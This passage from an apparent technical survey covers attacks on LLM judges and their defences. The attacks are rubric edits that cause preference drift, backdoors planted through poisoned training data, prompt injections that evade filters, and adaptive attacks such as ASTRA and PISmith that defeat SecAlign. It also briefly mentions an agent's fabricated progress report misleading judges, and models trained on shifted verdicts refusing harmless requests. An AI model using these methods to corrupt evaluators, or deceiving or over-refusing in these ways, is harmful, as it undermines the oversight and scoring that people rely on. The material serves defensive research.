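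Ding and colleagues call the result rubric-induced preference drift. Let $\text{Agr}$ be the share of comparisons on which the judge agrees with the human labels. An edit from rubric $\mathcal{R}$ to $\mathcal{R}'$ causes drift if

$$\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}') < \text{Agr}_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}) - \tau$$

$$\text{Agr}_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}') \ge \text{Agr}_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}) - \epsilon$$

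where $\tau$ is the smallest loss on the target that counts as drift and $\epsilon$ is a small loss that the benchmark test tolerates.

To find such edits, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the rubric repeatedly and Qwen3-14B judge answers with each version. DeepSeek-V3 received examples of the judge's supposed mistakes. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target examples were correct verdicts that the researchers had relabelled as wrong. DeepSeek-V3's attempts to improve the rubric therefore made it worse on the target. The researchers chose the version with the lowest agreement on the target among those that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark examples.

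The table gives Qwen3-14B's agreement with human labels on new examples, before and after the edit.

| Target domain | Agreement on the benchmark | Agreement on the target | Loss on the target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 |
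| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 |

After the edit, the judge's agreement on the RMB dataset was barely above the 50% that random choice would give, while its benchmark score improved.

The edits look reasonable. One edited helpfulness rubric favoured direct answers and penalised context the user did not request. One harmlessness rubric favoured the answer that engaged least with a risky premise. When a user asked whether the assistant cheats at games, the judge originally preferred an answer that explained why cheating is unfair, but under the edited rubric it preferred a bare denial.

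In blind comparisons, two language models and human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so a colleague who reviews only the wording of such an edit would probably approve it.

Switching to a different judge model does not solve the problem either. With the same edited rubric, agreement on the RMB dataset fell from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

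The attack needs labelled examples from the target domain. Ding and colleagues used up to 1,000 for the search and another 1,000 to select the rubric, which an employee might have but an outside contributor might not. But the search can be crude. When Ding and colleagues generated rubrics without feedback and applied the same selection rule, agreement on real-world requests still fell by 4.7 points.

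That selection rule also limits what the study can show about accidental drift. For comparison, the researchers tuned some rubrics only to the benchmark, as an honest developer might. But they also chose the final version of these rubrics for its low agreement on the target, so it is still unclear how much drift honest editing causes.

The method also suggests an attack that requires no permission to edit the rubric. If an organisation uses a model to improve its rubric automatically, someone who supplies the examples could mislabel them so that the model writes a harmful edit.

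### Models trained on the shifted verdicts

A drifting judge can pass its preferences on to models trained on its labels. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They trained models on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

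DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting versions of a Llama model. The table shows how often it chose the version trained with the edited rubric; 50% would mean no difference.

| Training pairs and test questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the target domain | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both from the benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |

The damage extended to the benchmark domain, where the edited rubric had passed its test. Agreement measures how many verdicts are wrong but not which ones. Two rubrics can cause the same number of errors, but if one rubric's errors consistently favour short answers, a model trained on its verdicts learns to give short answers. Ding and colleagues describe one trained model that gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have been better, and another that refused harmless requests.

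*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that the damage to a model may be permanent by the time anyone detects the manipulation. This seems too pessimistic for a developer who has kept the answer pairs and an earlier version of the model. They can relabel the pairs with a sound rubric and retrain from the earlier version, although they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

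### Judges that barely follow their rubric

A rubric edit can do harm only if the rubric affects the judge's verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with clinician-written criteria. They reversed the meaning of the criteria and left the answers unchanged, so the judge's verdicts should have reversed too. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% on answers from a Llama model.

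In a second test, they kept the criterion and compared an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the answers. The researchers checked this material by hand, but faults in it may still explain some of the failures.

These results don't contradict the rubric attack, because Ding and colleagues used larger judges that compared two answers under a complete rubric, whereas Qwen2.5-7B checked single answers against single criteria. A judge that ignores its rubric is hard to attack through the rubric, but it is also a poor evaluator. An organisation can run the reversal test before it relies on a judge. If reversing a criterion rarely changes the verdict, even a careful review of the rubric is little help in predicting how the judge will grade.

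### Backdoors in the judge's weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who enters a candidate model and tampers with the evaluator's training. The evaluator learns to give the top score to answers that contain the trigger, and the candidate puts the trigger in every answer. Other candidates don't use the trigger, so their scores look normal.

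The study covers three levels of access to the evaluator's training:

- In web poisoning, the attacker publishes text containing the trigger and hopes that the developer collects it. They can't choose its score, but they can write good text that is likely to earn a high one.
- In malicious annotation, the attacker writes both the text and its score but can't choose which examples the developer uses.
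- In weight poisoning, the attacker controls the text, the scores and the selection, for example because they trained the judge that the victim downloads.

Tong and colleagues trained a judge based on Mistral-7B and poisoned 10% of its training examples. They tried three triggers: a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The table gives the judge's average score out of 5 for the attacker's answers to 80 questions, before and after poisoning.

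| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Malicious annotation | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Weight poisoning | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

Web poisoning worked only with the rare word, and even then the judge gave the top score to just one answer in 80. With weight poisoning, the rare word produced the top score 93.8% of the time. An attacker with that much control also needs few poisoned examples, since poisoning 1% of the training data raised the average score above 4.5.

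For a judge that compares two answers, poisoning the weights with the rare word as the trigger raised the attacker's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. With the subtler triggers, the win rate fell to 10% or less. The evidence that inconspicuous backdoors work is therefore limited to judges that score one answer at a time.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor. On answers without the trigger, the judge with the most effective backdoor matched GPT-4o-mini's score 45% of the time, up from 42.5% before poisoning. Some other poisoned judges did worse on this test, by up to 18.7 points, so a careful user might have noticed those.

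The backdoor's trigger can also be outside the submission. When Tong and colleagues put it in the rubric, the judge gave the top score 67.5% of the time. Someone who edits a rubric could therefore activate a backdoor that someone else planted in the judge's weights.

### Why filtering submissions does not help

A filter that scans submissions can't detect an edited rubric, because the submissions contain no attack. It may also miss a backdoor, because the trigger in the submission may be an ordinary style of writing that only the poisoned judge treats as special.

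Tong and colleagues tried three ways to detect answers that contain a trigger. The first looked for words that made a sentence less probable. It flagged 93.8% of answers with the rare word, but also 82.5% of answers without a trigger. The second looked for words that caused abrupt changes in a model's internal activity, and it never flagged the rare word or the writing style. The third used a larger model to check whether the judge's written reasons matched its score, and it flagged answers without a trigger more often than answers with one. Paraphrasing every submission might remove some triggers, but it would also change the style that the judge is often supposed to assess.

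Finding a trigger by examining the weights is also difficult. Maloyan's thesis describes the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, in which competitors had a backdoored model and knew its harmful outputs. The best method found inputs that produced almost exactly those outputs, scoring 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match. But the inputs scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Maloyan concludes that controlling data before training should take priority over auditing the finished model.

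Backdoors are also hard to confirm in judges, because even clean judges have strings that raise the scores they give, such as the "master keys" that Zhao and colleagues found. A string that earns full marks in an audit may therefore reflect an ordinary weakness rather than a deliberate backdoor.

Good benchmark results don't show that training data is clean either. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, designed poisoned data that also improves a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and open-ended questions, using small Qwen and Gemma models. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data. In all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on at least 82% of new inputs containing the trigger.

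In some scenarios, the attacker poisoned only the benchmark's test questions. The developer then had a language model write new training examples based on those questions and removed any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on a sentiment task, which is close to judging, and used the subject of the text as the backdoor trigger. The model learned to label anything about AI as negative. A marking model with a similar backdoor could mark down every essay on a certain subject, even if the students wrote nothing unusual.

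### Who may change the evaluator

The most basic control is to limit who can edit the prompt, rubric, training data and weights. None of these studies tested access control, but it clearly helps, because someone who can't edit the rubric can't carry out a rubric attack directly. Anyone with a candidate in the evaluation should have no such access, since the *BadJudge* attack depends on one party controlling both the candidate and the evaluator. A second person should approve each change, and a log should record who made it. The log can deter employees, who could lose their jobs, but not anonymous attackers who poison web pages.

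Digital signatures can ensure that the evaluator uses the approved version. The reviewer signs the files with a private key, and the software does not run if a file no longer matches its signature. The signature should cover everything that can change a verdict, including the examples in the prompt, the reference answers, the judge's name and version, and the code that reads the judge's reply. The software also has to check the files when it uses them. In the pipeline that Xia and colleagues tested, a file that changed after its last check was still accepted.

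The nearest test of signing is in Maloyan's thesis, which signed the tool calls of AI agents rather than judge prompts. Each call carried a code that only a holder of a secret key could produce, which added less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Signing and several other defences together reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% over 847 scenarios.

A signature shows that someone approved a rubric, but not that the rubric is fair. Reviewers liked the edited rubrics in Ding and colleagues' tests, so they might well have signed them.

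### Testing a new rubric on real material

Whoever approves a rubric should therefore check the verdicts it produces as well as its wording. Ding and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack: adding correctly judged examples to the prompt, taking the majority verdict of three judges, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table gives the remaining loss of agreement on the target, in percentage points.

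| Target domain | No defence | Correct examples | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The panel helped little because all three judges used the same edited rubric. The second benchmark did better on three of the targets but failed completely in the worst case, where the edited rubric raised agreement on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2% while agreement on the target stayed at 54.7%. Extra benchmarks help only if they resemble the material the judge will grade.

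Testing the rubric on a sample of that material is safer, but it can take many human labels. By a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an organisation needs about 30 labelled comparisons per rubric for a loss of 27.9 points, about 330 for 9.5 points, and about 1,400 for 4.6 points. A spot check of 50 comparisons would reliably catch only the most extreme attack.

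A cheaper method is to run the old and new rubrics on the same unlabelled material and have people look only at the verdicts that changed. Let $b$ be the share of verdicts that went from right to wrong and $f$ the share that went from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{Agr}_{\text{old}} - \text{Agr}_{\text{new}} = b - f \le b + f$$

so the share of verdicts that changed is at least as large as the loss of agreement. A rubric that costs 27.9 points must change at least 27.9% of the verdicts. Reviewers can label a sample of the changes to see whether most of them are improvements. Ding and colleagues recommend auditing individual cases but did not test it against their attack. The comparison also needs an earlier rubric that the organisation trusts, so it can't protect a rubric that was biased from the start.

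### Re-evaluation with another judge

A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the part the attacker changed. If the weights have a backdoor, a judge from another supplier can expose it. In the *BadJudge* experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answers an average of 1.61 out of 5, while the poisoned judge gave them 4.90. If the attacker edited the rubric, the second judge needs a separately written one, because the edited rubrics also misled the other models Ding and colleagues tried.

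Maloyan proposes a similar check in which the organisation compares the current model $f$ with a trusted reference, such as an earlier version:

$$D_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output for an input $x$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are. A large average difference may indicate tampering. But a backdoored judge behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so the difference could be small on ordinary test questions. The organisation should also run the check on real submissions, separately for each candidate, because an overall average can hide the effect of one candidate's trigger.

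### Checking and repairing data and weights

A buyer can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that a downloaded judge is the file its supplier published, but not to learn how the supplier trained it. The buyer also needs a record of the training data, with the source and contributor of each example. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the developer can use this record to remove their examples and retrain the judge.

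Fingerprints of individual web pages are also useful. Tong and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can buy expired web addresses that a published dataset still links to, and put new content there. A fingerprint taken when the dataset's authors collected the page would reveal the switch, but it would not help if the page was already poisoned. None of these studies measured how well such records protect judges.

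Repairs to poisoned weights have had more testing. Tong and colleagues took two judges trained from the same base model, one for scoring and one for comparing answers, and averaged their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.5\,\theta_A + 0.5\,\theta_B$$

Although both judges had backdoors, merging them reduced the rate at which the attacker's answers got the top score from 93.8%, for the original scoring judge, to zero. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers also rose, from 45% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data reduced the top-score rate to 6.3%, but the developer has to be sure that the data is clean.

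Merging was much less effective when the judge compared two answers. The attacker's win rate fell from 95% to 58.8%, still far above the 22.5% before poisoning. In the web-poisoning case, the win rate rose after merging, from 31.2% to 46.2%. An organisation that uses a judge to compare answers can't rely on merging to remove a backdoor, so if it has good reason to suspect one, it should replace the judge.

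## Filters, hardened evaluators and panels of evaluators

An organiser can also protect the evaluator itself, without working out who might attack it. A filter screens each submission before the judge reads it. Extra training can make the judge less likely to obey instructions inside a submission, and a panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Each defence can look strong against an attacker who doesn't know about it but fail against one who does.

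### How filters look for attacks

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict, such as strings that automated searches produce. Maloyan and Namiot built one from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their filter measured perplexity in overlapping windows of 50 tokens and also flagged submissions whose perplexity varied sharply between windows, because an injected passage often differs from the text around it. An attacker who expects this filter can write the attack in ordinary English or make the search favour fluent strings, as JudgeDeceiver does.

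A pattern filter searches for known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or to output a certain number. It is fast and needs little compute, but it misses reworded commands and may flag a legitimate essay about prompt injection.

A trained detector is a classifier that learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so it can recognise rewordings that a fixed list would miss. Some detectors, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are public, so an attacker can download one and revise an attack in private until the detector no longer flags it.

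A filter can use a known-answer test to check whether a submission can take control of a model. It tells a model separate from the judge to repeat a secret word, then shows that model the submission. If the reply lacks the word, the submission has probably hijacked the model. DataSentinel is a model trained for this test. An attacker who knows about the test can write an injection that leaves the secret word in the reply but still works on the judge. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble et al., 2026) gives an example in which such an attack defeated DataSentinel every time.

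### How many attacks get through

In April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot measured how often their four attacks evaded three of these filters. Their trained detector was RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts. The last column is the product of the three separate evasion rates, which is the rate expected if each filter missed attacks independently of the others.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Pattern filter | Trained detector | All three together | All three, if independent |
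|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic injection | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Complex word bombardment | 38.2% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Contextual misdirection | 52.7% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| Adaptive search | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 42.1% | 25.1% |

The real combined rates are 1.7 to 3.2 times the expected ones, so the filters tend to miss the same attacks. An extra filter therefore helps less than its own detection rate suggests. An attack that evades every filter still has to fool the judge. However, the adaptive search used feedback from the judge models, and Maloyan and Namiot don't describe tuning it against the filters. An attacker who tuned it against them might evade them more often.

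### The cost to honest candidates

Maloyan and Namiot did not measure how often their filters flagged honest work. Li and colleagues did so in 2025 with RobustJudge, their framework for testing judges, when they compared eight defences on judges that score translations. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded, or 66% in the comparison for StruQ's format.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest work preserved |
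|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks answers that are hard to predict | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Checks each passage separately | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| LLM detector | Asks a language model whether the answer is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Retokenisation | Splits words into unusual fragments | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
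| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's task after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning | Tells the judge to ignore instructions in the answer | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| StruQ's format | Uses reserved markers, without StruQ's training | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The last column shows the share of harmless answers accepted for the three filters, and how well the judge's scores for unattacked answers held up for the other defences. The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted the evaluation of many honest answers, while those that didn't cause this disruption barely reduced successful attacks or slightly increased them.

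Li and colleagues average the attack success rate and the share of honest work lost, so a lower score is better. The LLM detector had the best result, at 30.3%, although it rejected a third of the harmless answers. But by the same formula, a judge with no defence would score slightly better, at 29.9%. The formula also weights both rates equally, whereas an exam board that must not fail honest students needs different weights from a developer who can discard doubtful training examples with little loss.

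The wording of the evaluation prompt mattered more than adding markers or warnings. An attack that imitates a completed answer succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with one prompt template and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then changed one component of the template at a time and kept the changes that helped. This reduced the success rate to 14.2%, but they did not test attacks tuned to the new template.

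Newer detectors have not solved the problem of rejecting honest work. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard 2 on scientific papers and rejected every paper that the detector flagged as containing an injection. This method accepted only 10.6% of the weak papers, but it also rejected 88.1% of the good ones. However, the papers in this comparison contained injections, so many of the rejections may have been correct detections, and the figure does not show how often the detector would reject an honest paper.

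Long documents make false alarms more likely. PromptGuard 2 can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average paper had about 10,000, so the filter had to check at least two dozen overlapping passages per paper. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless passages, independently of one another, it would flag 71% of 24-passage papers with no injected text.

Datta and colleagues' filter, SONAR, is meant to remove injected sentences without rejecting the whole document. It uses an entailment model to compare each sentence with the user's instruction and with neighbouring sentences, then deletes those that conflict with the task, along with related sentences nearby. They report attack success rates close to zero. The filter suits an assistant that only needs facts from a page, but a judge is supposed to notice when a student goes off topic, and deleting those sentences could raise the student's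 mark.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign, as described in *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025), train the model itself to separate instructions from data. Both reserve special tokens that mark where the data begins and ends. A program deletes these tokens from any untrusted text, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The model learns from examples in which the data contains an instruction and the right response ignores it. In an evaluator, the rubric would go in the instruction part and the submission in the data part.

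StruQ trains the model to reproduce correct responses, while SecAlign trains it to prefer a response that follows the trusted instruction over one that follows the injected instruction. Both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks almost to zero. GCG, an automated search that replaces one token at a time to make the attacker's chosen output more likely, still succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time but almost never against SecAlign.

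Some of SecAlign's success depended on its developers looking for the attacker's text only at the start of the output. When Datta and colleagues counted it anywhere in the output, simple attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time, and attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 21.6% of the time. If a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, an injection could take effect halfway through. SecAlign also did badly on an unfamiliar coding task, where attacks succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 83% for an undefended model.

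### Attackers who study the defence

In July 2025, Pandya and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the model could defeat both defences. Their attack, ASTRA, uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It looks for extra tokens that make the model concentrate on the injected instruction and neglect everything else. In simplified notation, the search minimises

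$$L = \sum_h w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} a_{h,j}\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the set of tokens in the injected instruction, and $a_{h,j}$ is the attention that attention head $h$ gives to token $j$. The weight $w_h$ is larger for heads that strongly affect the attacker's chosen output. The sum reaches zero when all heads with nonzero weight put all their attention on the injected instruction. ASTRA then improves the result with an ordinary GCG search.

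A few more tokens made ASTRA much more successful against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SecAlign. It succeeded on 20% of 40 examples with 20 extra tokens, 57.5% with 25 and 72.5% with 35. GCG alone reached 45% with 35. The original tests of SecAlign allowed only 20 extra tokens, but an essay or a trace has room for thousands.

ASTRA requires the model's parameters, so keeping them private blocks the direct version of the attack. In *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, March 2026), the attacker can only send inputs to the defended model and see its outputs. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to write injections, with a reward of 1 when the defended model carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise.

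Ordinary training failed because a strong defence blocks nearly every early attempt. The attack model then settles on a few phrases that happened to work and stops exploring. PISmith adds a reward for variety when the attempts become too similar. It also multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by

$$\gamma = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}$$

whenever the success rate $\bar r$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\gamma_{\max} = 5$, the rarest successes count almost five times as much as usual.

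Yin and colleagues trained the attack model on 100 examples from one set of questions and tested it on 13 sets. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model from a later version of SecAlign.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed, handwritten attacks | 4–7% |
| Searches that revise each attack separately | 11–21% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one attempt | 5% |
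| PISmith, one attempt | 87% |
| PISmith, at least one success in ten attempts | 100% |

Commercial models were also vulnerable. In a test where an agent takes a single step, fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5-nano, but PISmith succeeded 95% of the time. On AgentDojo, where the agent must complete a longer harmful action, PISmith succeeded against the same model 24% of the time. More varied training examples raised that rate to 52%.

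Yin and colleagues also attacked seven filters and prompt-based defences and found none that both resisted the attack and preserved the model's usefulness. They used the test sets from *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform that reports both attack success and performance on the user's task. Most of the tasks were question answering or summarisation, so the exact rates may not apply to grading. But the attacks show that a low success rate for handwritten injections is poor evidence of safety against someone who can practise on the defended model.

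### Training for the same output with and without an attack

A model that learns to distrust outside text may also stop doing useful work. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had permission to change a password and could get the verification code through one of its tools. The original model used the code to finish the job, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for it.

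RAISED, published in October 2026, tries to preserve the original model's behaviour. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, solves them and writes injections for the tool results. A second copy then learns to give the same output whether or not an injection is present. The training minimises

$$L = \sum_i D_{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the frozen model's set of probabilities for token $i$ after reading the clean text, and $p_\theta$ is the second copy's. The text that the second copy reads, $h_i'$, is sometimes clean and sometimes contains an injection, but the target $q_i$ stays the same.

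The table shows AgentDojo results for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. SecAlign++ is the method used to train Meta-SecAlign, and Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it.

| Defence | Attack success | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% |
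| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

Spotlighting failed here, but in 2024 its developers found that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). Although the models and attacks differed, the contrast is a reason for an organisation to retest old defences on the model it uses.

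RAISED keeps more of the agent's usefulness than SecAlign++ at about the same attack success rate. However, Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign also looked safe against fixed attacks before PISmith. They also tested only agents, but a developer could apply the method to a judge by training it to give an attacked submission the same score as the clean version.

Xin and colleagues took a similar approach to peer review, training the attacker and the reviewer in turn. In each round, an attack model based on Qwen writes eight injections for a paper and receives a reward equal to the rise in the paper's score. Once trained, it writes new injections. The reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, then reviews the attacked papers and learns to prefer its review of the clean version to its review of the attacked one. The next round trains the attacker against the improved reviewer.

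They trained on 500 papers and tested on papers from another conference. The table compares SafeReview, the final reviewer, with the original reviewer and one trained for a single round.

| Attacker | Weak papers accepted: original → one round → SafeReview | Good papers rejected: original → one round → SafeReview |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% → 40.5% → 38.2% | 25.9% → 37.5% → 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% → 46.6% → 45.3% | 14.7% → 28.2% → 21.6% |
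| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% → 40.6% → 37.0% | 29.5% → 30.4% → 34.4% |

Without an attack, the original reviewer accepted 30.1% of the weak papers. Against Qwen3-4B, SafeReview therefore removed a little over half of the attack's effect, mostly in the first round. On clean submissions, it also rejected fewer of the good papers than the original reviewer did (36.7% compared with 45.9%). Both rates are too high for either model to decide alone which papers to accept.

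### Text that misleads without giving orders

A hardened model learns not to follow instructions in a submission, but false statements can still mislead it, such as an author's claim that an independent laboratory has repeated the experiment. The judge has to take such claims into account because they are part of the work it is judging. A known-answer test won't detect the lie either, since a model that reads it can still repeat a secret word.

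False claims don't always mislead evaluators. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments claiming that someone had already audited a program did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. In the web-task experiment described earlier, however, an agent's made-up account of its progress did mislead some judges, perhaps because they were poor at checking it against the screenshots, whereas the reviewing models could check the code directly.

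Training a judge to give the same score with and without an extra passage does not solve this problem, because the score should stay the same only when the passage is irrelevant. A genuine new experiment should change the score and an invented one should not, yet the two passages could be identical word for word. Training on the text alone cannot teach a judge to tell them apart, so it needs evidence from outside the submission. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only instruction-style attacks. Persuasive wording is harder still to defend against, because every claim in the text may be true.

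### When a majority can outvote an attack

A panel of judges helps when an attack fools only a few of its members. Suppose a panel has $n$ judges, where $n$ is odd, and an attack fools each of them independently with probability $p$. The attack wins a majority with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If an attack has an independent chance $p = 0.3$ of fooling each of five judges, the chance that it fools exactly three is 13.2%, exactly four 2.8%, and all five 0.2%. It therefore fools a majority about 16% of the time, roughly half the rate for one judge.

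| Chance of fooling each judge | Three independent judges | Five independent judges | Seven independent judges | Any number of identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 60% |

Adding identical judges to a panel changes nothing, because they all make the same mistake. If the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows (Condorcet's jury theorem). The reverse holds when an attack fools each independent judge more than half the time, so the panel does worse than a single judge and gets worse as it grows.

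The judges on real panels fall somewhere between independent and identical. If five judges behaved identically in half of all attacks and independently in the rest, an attack that fooled each one 30% of the time would fool a majority about 23% of the time.

Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so organisers can't assume that the judges on a panel will fail independently. Maloyan and Namiot found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks that had worked on one open-weight judge also worked on another, depending on the type of attack. Between 22.4% and 35.2% of attacks transferred from open-weight judges to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A mixed panel is therefore harder to fool than one built from similar models, but its members still share weaknesses.

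The attacker from *SafeReview* transferred even better to some newer models. Xin and colleagues tried it on 300 papers without further training. The share of weak papers that Gemini 3 Flash accepted rose from 19.9% to 84.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly vulnerable. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 32.7% to 51.6%. An attack developed on a different reviewer could therefore sway most of the votes on a panel of two Gemini models and GPT-5.4.

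Running the same model several times gives even less protection. DeepReviewer-14B produces four reviews of each paper, and the attack usually made all four give the same rating. On a subset of 140 papers, the average standard deviation of the ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The wording of the reviews stayed as varied as before, so they still looked like four separate opinions. An organiser could treat unusually close agreement as a warning sign, although good judges will also agree about some honest papers.

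### Why one panel did so much better than its weakest judge

Maloyan and Namiot's adaptive search fooled Gemma-3-4B 73.8% of the time but a panel of seven models only 19.3% of the time. Voting alone can't explain the drop, because the attack would win a majority 92% of the time against seven independent judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B. Maloyan similarly argues in the thesis that Gemma-3-4B is fooled too often to meet the condition in Condorcet's theorem that each voter be right more than half the time, so the improvement has to come from the other kinds of model on the panel.

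We can roughly estimate how robust those other models were. Suppose that Gemma-3-4B is on a panel with six judges that an attack fools independently and equally often. To win at least four of the seven votes 19.3% of the time, the attack would have to fool each of the six about 29% of the time. But the panels also required 60% agreement, and four votes out of seven is only 57%. If the attack needed five votes, it would have to fool each of the six about 44% of the time, which is close to the rates for GPT-4 (45.7%) and Claude 3 Opus (42.9%).

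The result is therefore plausible if most of the panel was about as robust as those two models. But an organiser with access to them would not have used Gemma-3-4B alone, so the improvement over the best single judge, from 42.9% to 19.3%, is a better measure of what the panel adds.

The result for five models is harder to explain. The adaptive search fooled that panel 26.8% of the time. If the panel consisted of the five judges in the study and they erred independently, their separate rates imply 66%. If the attack was tuned to Gemma-3-4B and fooled the others only at the measured transfer rates, it would still fool the panel about half the time. Maloyan and Namiot describe the panels only as varied combinations of sizes and architectures, so the reason for the gap is unclear, and a different panel may not give the same reduction.

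A panel can also fail without reaching the wrong verdict. Maloyan and Namiot drew some of their attacks from a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, where entrants wrote essays to make LLM judges disagree as much as possible. If a panel refers every disagreement to a person, an attacker can use such essays to overload the reviewers. A strict agreement rule can also withhold correct verdicts, as it did for most of the real findings in Fujiyama and Shamim's scanner.

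### How to test a defence

Fixed attacks are a useful first test because they are easy to run and repeat, and a defence that fails them needs no further study. Passing them is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success.

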